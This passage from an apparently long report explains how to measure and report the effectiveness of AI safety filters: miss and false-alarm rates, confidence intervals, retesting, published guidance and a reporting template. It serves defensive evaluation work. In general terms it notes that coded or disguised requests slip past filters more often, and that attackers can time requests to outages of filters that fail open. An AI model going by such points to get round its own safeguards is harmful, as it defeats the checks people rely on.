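| Lower threshold, so the filter blocks more | The old upper limit on misses | False alarms |
| Higher threshold, so the filter blocks less | The old upper limit on false alarms | Misses |
| Wider policy | Results for the old types of harm | Results for the new types |
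| New underlying model | Verdicts of a separate filter that reads only requests | Results for answers, and for any probe inside the model |
| New mix of requests | Miss rates for kinds already tested | The shares of each kind, and any new kinds |

Changes to the threshold need the least new testing. A lower threshold blocks everything the old one blocked and more, so it cannot add misses on the same requests. If the supplier stored the risk scores, it can recalculate both error rates without running the filter again. But a supplier that tries many thresholds and reports the best result needs to confirm it on a fresh test set, because some of the improvement may be luck.

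Retraining has less predictable effects. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make a program. They see no way to become confident in a repair except by running the program for a long time without a failure caused by it. So a supplier that retrains a filter after finding one miss in a million tests cannot just subtract that miss and keep the other results.

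Machine time is not a serious obstacle, since rerunning a million stored requests takes only about a day. But the stored set becomes less informative as developers learn which requests it contains and adjust the filter to them. Repeated attempts also make a pass less meaningful. If a supplier submits ten versions that all have exactly the maximum permitted miss rate, and each takes a fresh zero-failure test at 95% confidence, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes.

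## What an evaluation report should state

A supplier can test its filter well and still publish a figure that readers can't interpret. A claim such as "blocks 99% of harmful requests" could be based on 100 test requests or 100,000, on blunt questions or disguised ones, and on an old version of the filter or the current one. According to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, there is no agreed way to judge whether an AI developer's safeguards work or to compare them between companies. Several official bodies and researchers have published guidance on parts of the problem, but much of it concerns language models in general and some of it excludes filters.

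### Guidance that covers filters

The AI Security Institute's advice applies most directly. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and under what assumptions.
2. Describe the safeguards.
3. Collect evidence that they work, with help from outsiders.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Explain why the evidence and the plan are sufficient, preferably with outside review.

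UK AISI counts content filters among "system safeguards", which stop people who already have access to a model from getting harmful help. In the first of UK AISI's five steps, the developer turns a rule for users into a requirement for the safeguards. For example, "Users may not use the model for cyber attacks" becomes "the safeguards must prevent users from using the model for cyber attacks". The requirement defines what counts as a failure of the filter, which the rule for users does not. The five steps do not prescribe a particular failure figure.

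The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also covers filters in its voluntary guide *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (second public draft, January 2025). The guide lists classifiers that detect misuse among the possible safeguards. It deals only with deliberate misuse that threatens public safety or national security, such as help with weapons or the creation of child sexual abuse material, so it does not cover a filter against mild insults.

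NIST is most specific about red teams. For each exercise, developers should record the risk it addresses, the goal they gave the team, the members' expertise, and the team's resources, access and time. They should also summarise how far the team succeeded and how its members interpret the result. The team should know at least as much about the system as a real attacker could, and the developer should report any gaps in the team's knowledge of the safeguards. These details let a reader judge whether 1,000 hours without a successful attack came from specialists or from people guessing.

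GovAI recommends that developers report false alarms on harmless prompts, which neither of those lists of evidence singles out. It also recommends reporting results for each category of biological risk, how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards, and how well the model performs once they have. Developers should report all of this for every major way they offer a model, since safeguards may differ between platforms. These recommendations cover only biology and have not had formal peer review, but they would suit most filters. For example, an operator that switches from holding answers back to streaming them changes how much harmful text a user can see, even if the classifier stays the same.

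Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online intermediary services, except the smallest, to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation at least once a year. Very large platforms must break the accuracy indicators down by official EU language. The Act defines content moderation as action on material that users of the service provide, which fits a filter on social media posts. A chatbot's answers come from the operator's own model, so it is doubtful whether the duty covers a filter on them. Article 15 also doesn't specify a denominator for the error rate. Wrongful removals are a far smaller share of everything posted, which is how Meta reports them, than of what the platform removed.

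### Guidance on benchmarks and statistics

Other recent documents cover benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring method. Best-practice guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, excludes safeguard testing, including automated tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced an initial draft on benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, with comments due by 31 March 2026. NIST expects to write guidelines for other types of evaluation later.

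Sending a filter 2,000 stored requests is much like running a benchmark, so the advice on benchmarks should be useful for that part of a supplier's testing. It is much less useful for testing against attackers who change their approach after each refusal.

ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes an even newer NIST draft as a four-stage method for organisations to develop tests that suit their own objectives. The comment period closed on 6 October 2026 (NIST, 2026), so the draft's final content is not settled.

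The most useful statistical advice is to distinguish *benchmark accuracy* from *generalized accuracy*, as NIST AI 800-3 does, which NIST's *New Report* introduced in February 2026. Benchmark accuracy is a system's performance on the questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is its performance on the larger population of similar questions that the test questions might have come from. The two need different intervals, and evaluators often don't say which accuracy they mean.

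If a filter always gives the same request the same verdict and misses 20 of 2,000 requests, its miss rate on those requests is exactly 1%, because rerunning the test would give the same 20 misses. A report needs an uncertainty interval only for claims about other requests. A clear difference between two filters on one test set therefore may not be good evidence of which would do better on a new one. NIST notes the same effect among language models.

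The distinction also affects how a supplier should allocate its tests. NIST separates variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. If a filter gives fixed verdicts on requests, the second kind of variation is zero, so repeating a request adds no information. Repeats are informative when the filter checks a model's answers, because each attempt may produce a different text.

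*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed checklist. It is a reporting standard for tests of whether a model has dangerous knowledge of chemistry or biology. Its 28 criteria cover the number of test items, how people or models graded the answers, the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and the uncertainty of the results. A reviewer gives a report one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies.

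McCaslin and colleagues wrote the criteria for benchmarks of a model's abilities and warn that the criteria are not sufficient for red-teaming. They stress that the score measures only the quality of reporting. A supplier could get full marks for a clear report on a bad filter, and that report would still help a customer decide whether to buy it.

### What developers publish

Developers of the largest models usually publish their safety tests in model reports, also called system cards. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) uses STREAM to compare OpenAI's report for o3, Anthropic's for Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. These reports were among the most detailed of their time, but each contained useful details that the others lacked, which makes it hard to compare even fairly open companies.

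McCaslin and colleagues write that companies often omit basic details of their methods from model reports, or change a published test without fully explaining how. For its o3 report, for example, OpenAI replaced the multiple-choice questions in a test of laboratory protocols with open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. Readers can't compare the new score with earlier ones unless they know exactly what changed.

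A report should give separate results for the filter and for the whole service, so that the filter doesn't get credit for the model's own refusals. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 harmful requests to a model with a filter on its answers. The model refuses 900, and the filter blocks 90 of the 100 harmful answers that remain. The service has stopped 99% of the requests, but the filter has missed 10% of the harmful answers it had to judge. An attacker who knows how to get past the refusals faces a much weaker barrier than the 99% figure implies. Testing a model only with its safeguards on can similarly hide what it could do if someone bypassed them. NIST suggests testing a model without safeguards, with them, and as part of the finished product.

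Cunningham and colleagues published more informative figures for Anthropic's production filter than a bare percentage. They stated what counted as a serious vulnerability, how many queries the red team sent, roughly how long it worked and how much live traffic the filter flagged. They found one such vulnerability in 198,000 queries. If the queries were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 1 in 8 million to 1 in 36,000, a factor of more than 200. Attackers' queries are not independent, so even this range is only a rough guide. A reader who sees only "1 in 198,000" could easily think the rate was known precisely.

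### A template for filter reports

The template below combines published advice with requirements drawn from the earlier comparison of measures. The last column gives each item's source. Most of the advice was written for models or for AI services in general, so applying it to filters is an inference even where a source is named.

| What to state | Why a reader needs it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy, and what counts as a failure | Filters with different policies can disagree without either failing | UK AISI on requirements; Zhao on failures |
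| Unit and denominator: harmful requests, conversations or tasks | The same misses can give very different rates | Zhao |
| Number of misses, number of tests and interval | A percentage alone hides the size of the test | McCaslin and colleagues; Zhao |
| Source of the test requests, share of each kind, number of variants | A test of easy or repetitive requests flatters the filter | McCaslin and colleagues on test construction; Zhao on the mix |
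| Who or what judged the results, and how often the judge errs in each direction | A judge's mistakes can outnumber real misses | McCaslin and colleagues; Zhao |
| Threshold, and false alarm rate at that threshold | A filter can reduce misses by blocking more harmless requests | GovAI on false alarms; threshold inferred |
| Assumed number of harmful requests, and resulting misses per hour or day | Exposure depends on demand as well as on the miss rate | Inferred from functional safety |
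| Time unfiltered, and what the service does when the filter fails | A laboratory test doesn't reveal outages | Inferred from functional safety |
| Attackers' skill, access and hours, and their best result | An average says little about someone searching for a weakness | NIST |
| Versions of the filter, model and service; date; changes that end validity | Results may not apply after an update | McCaslin and colleagues on versions; UK AISI and Zhao on reassessment |

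All of this should be in one document. McCaslin and colleagues give no credit for details that appear only elsewhere, such as in a benchmark's original paper, because readers may never find them. A filter's policy may be too long to print in full, but the report can summarise it and identify the exact version.

Evaluators should choose test requests as carefully for measuring false alarms as for measuring misses. A filter for biological weapons will rarely block questions about cooking. It is more likely to block the kind of work that SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes, such as helping a graduate student fix a PCR (a common method of copying DNA) or contributing to the design of a new therapy. The report should give a false alarm rate for ordinary traffic, so that operators can estimate how many users the filter will wrongly block. It should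 also give a separate rate for harmless requests that are close to what the filter is meant to block, which biologists can use to judge whether the service is worth paying for.

A supplier should also decide before the test what result would be good enough. McCaslin and colleagues recommend defining such limits in advance and reporting whether the evaluators did so. Otherwise, a supplier can see a miss rate of 1.4% and then declare anything below 1.5% acceptable. NIST suggests leaving a margin of safety between the risk a developer estimates before release and the risk it anticipates in real use, partly because attackers may keep finding new ways around the safeguards. The margin should be larger for severe or uncertain risks. For a filter against nerve agents, the supplier should therefore aim for a miss rate well below the one the hazard analysis allows.

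The red-team item is the hardest to reduce to a number that can inform a decision. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues show one way to do it in *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*. In their hypothetical case, a red team estimates the effort needed to evade the safeguards, and the developer enters that estimate into a quantitative "uplift model" of the help that misusers could get, which contributes to an estimate of risk. The result depends on assumptions about how many people would try and how soon they would give up, so a report that uses such a model should list those assumptions next to the result.

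### Rewriting "blocks 99% of harmful requests"

Suppose the supplier of the invented filter wants to advertise that it blocks 99% of harmful requests. The first step is to recover the counts. These three tests would all justify the same slogan:

| Misses in the test | Miss rate | 95% interval | Misses a day at 100 harmful requests a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.0% | 0.03% to 5.4% | 0.03 to 5.4 |
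| 20 in 2,000 | 1.0% | 0.6% to 1.5% | 0.6 to 1.5 |
| 1,000 in 100,000 | 1.0% | 0.94% to 1.06% | 0.9 to 1.1 |

If the supplier ran the test with 2,000 requests, it could replace the slogan with this:

> The filter missed 20 of 2,000 harmful test requests (1.0%, 95% interval 0.6% to 1.5%). On a service that receives 100 harmful requests a day, the filter would miss about 0.6 to 1.5 a day.

That is about 0.025 to 0.064 misses an hour. For most customers the daily figure is easier to picture, and it makes clear that the number of misses depends on demand. Someone whose service gets 1,000 harmful requests a day can see that they should expect ten times as many misses.

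The report must state which kind of interval it uses. The range above is two-sided, with a 2.5% allowance for error at each end, and its upper limit is 1.54% before rounding. An acceptance test often needs only an upper limit, with the whole 5% allowance on that side. For the same 20 misses, this one-sided limit is 1.45%. If the customer's maximum is 1.5%, the filter passes under the one-sided limit and fails under the two-sided one, so the supplier and customer should agree on which to use before testing. As Zhao points out, failing would mean only that the evidence doesn't support accepting the filter. It would not prove that the filter is worse than the customer's maximum.

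The new wording is a big improvement, but the interval accounts only for random variation in which requests were sampled. It assumes that the 2,000 requests are independent and that the judge made no mistakes. If the requests are 200 questions in ten versions each, with the moderate correlation used in the section on testing, the interval widens to roughly 0.3% to 2.7%.

The daily figure is also uncertain because the number of harmful requests is an estimate. If the operator knows only that it is between 30 and 300 a day, the plausible range for misses widens from 0.6–1.5 a day to about 0.2–4.6. Most of that uncertainty comes from the number of harmful requests, so running more tests on the filter would do little to reduce it. This is another reason to publish the miss rate and the assumed number of harmful requests separately.

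A fuller version would add the other items in the template. Here is how it might read for an invented filter:

> In September 2026, we tested version 4.2 of the filter at the default threshold against version 7 of the chemical weapons policy. It missed 20 of 2,000 independent harmful requests (1.0%, 95% interval 0.6% to 1.5%). Of these requests, 90% were blunt, 9% were disguised as fiction and 1% were in code, which matches our estimate of the mix in use. Two chemists checked every verdict. The filter blocked 10 of 10,000 ordinary harmless requests (0.1%, interval 0.05% to 0.18%). In the past 30 days it was down for 43 minutes, during which the service let requests through unchecked. Five experienced testers with normal customer access spent 400 hours attacking it and found one method that worked on six of eight questions. These results expire after six months, or sooner if we retrain the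 filter, change the policy or replace the model.

At 100 harmful requests a day, the outage would have let through about three, in addition to the 18 to 46 that the filter would misjudge in 30 days. The successful attack matters more than the outage or the misjudgments, because one person could use that method repeatedly and share it with others. A customer should ask whether the supplier has fixed the weakness and whether the testers have tried again since.

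The statement still gives every miss equal weight, regardless of how much harm it could do. For a filter with a broad policy, the supplier should report severe misses separately, even though there will be fewer of them and the intervals will be wider. The mix of requests may also change, so the statement needs an expiry date and a list of changes that would invalidate it sooner.

### When to avoid "SIL" and "PFD"

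A supplier should not convert a result like this into a safety integrity level (SIL), even if the number falls inside one of IEC 61508's bands, because a SIL also depends on how the company developed the safety function. A company that has met all the requirements should state the function, the edition of the standard and the mode of operation alongside the SIL. If only the servers meet the hardware requirements, the company should mention the SIL only when describing the servers.

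The abbreviation "PFD" is risky for a different reason, which is that readers from different fields will understand it differently. Take a filter that misses 1% of harmful requests while it is running and is down 0.1% of the time, on a service that fails open. Its "PFD" could be any of these:

- 0.1%, if the reader takes it to mean the share of time the filter is unavailable.
- 1%, if the reader takes it to mean the chance that the running filter misses a harmful request.
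- About 1.1%, if the reader takes it to mean the chance that a harmful request gets through for either reason.

Zhao uses the abbreviation in the first two senses and states the simplifying assumptions clearly, but a supplier who copied only the abbreviation into a brochure would leave out those assumptions. "Miss rate per harmful request while running" is longer but has only one meaning. An engineer who needs PFDavg for a calculation can ask for the downtime and work out the value.

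GovAI sketches composite "safeguard levels", which would combine several kinds of result to show whether a deployment is adequate against a given type of attacker. These would help someone who has to approve a service quickly. A report that gives a level should also give the results behind it, because two filters could reach the same level for different reasons, one because it rarely misses anything and the other because the operator checks who its customers are.

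### Whether the details help attackers

A report that follows the template could help attackers who read it, but they would gain almost nothing from some items, such as the fact that the test had 2,000 requests, that two chemists checked the verdicts or that the false alarm rate is 0.1%.

A breakdown of miss rates by kind of request can help attackers, but operators need it to work out the miss rate for their own users. In the invented mix used earlier, the filter misses 0.2% of blunt requests and 37% of coded ones. Someone who started with blunt requests would need about 500 independent attempts on average to get one through, while someone who had read the breakdown would start with coded requests and need about three. Describing a successful attack in detail would be even more harmful, because others could copy it.

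Published guidance deals with this by separating what everyone sees from what an independent reviewer sees. NIST recommends that developers describe their safeguards in as much detail as they can "without rendering the safeguards ineffective". UK AISI accepts that some parties need not see commercially sensitive details, and suggests developers might publish a redacted version of their justification. McCaslin and colleagues let a developer omit sensitive information from its public report if the developer shares it with an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that party.

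The supplier could publish the overall miss rate, the counts, the interval, the false alarms and the hours of attack. The auditor would also receive the test requests, the breakdown by kind and the details of every successful attack. Large customers could see the breakdown under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor's statement should describe what the auditor did. From "we judged a random sample of 300 verdicts again and recalculated the miss rate", readers can work out which errors the audit could have caught. "We have seen the results" gives them little assurance.

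Letting the supplier alone decide what to keep secret would be unwise, because it could easily describe an embarrassing result as a dangerous one. McCaslin and colleagues cite companies in other industries that misled the public about safety. The drug company Merck, for example, obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market. An outside reviewer can check whether secrecy protects the public or only the supplier, as long as the supplier can't freely choose the reviewer or control what the reviewer may say.

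A supplier that publishes nothing also hinders its customers more than attackers. An attacker can discover that coded requests work by trying a few, while a customer who wants to know the miss rate needs thousands of labelled requests and permission to send them. Secrecy therefore delays a persistent attacker only slightly, though the delay is more useful for attacks that took experts hundreds of hours to find.

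Timing can reduce the conflict. NIST advises developers to consider whether they will learn of a weakness before the public does, and whether they can fix it quickly. A supplier could repair a weakness, have the red team check the repair and then publish the finding, much as software companies do with security flaws. This fails when the filter's weights are already available for download, since old copies will keep the weakness. Timing also matters for outages. Publishing last month's downtime is harmless, but if a service fails open, attackers could use a live status page to see when the filter is down and send their requests then.
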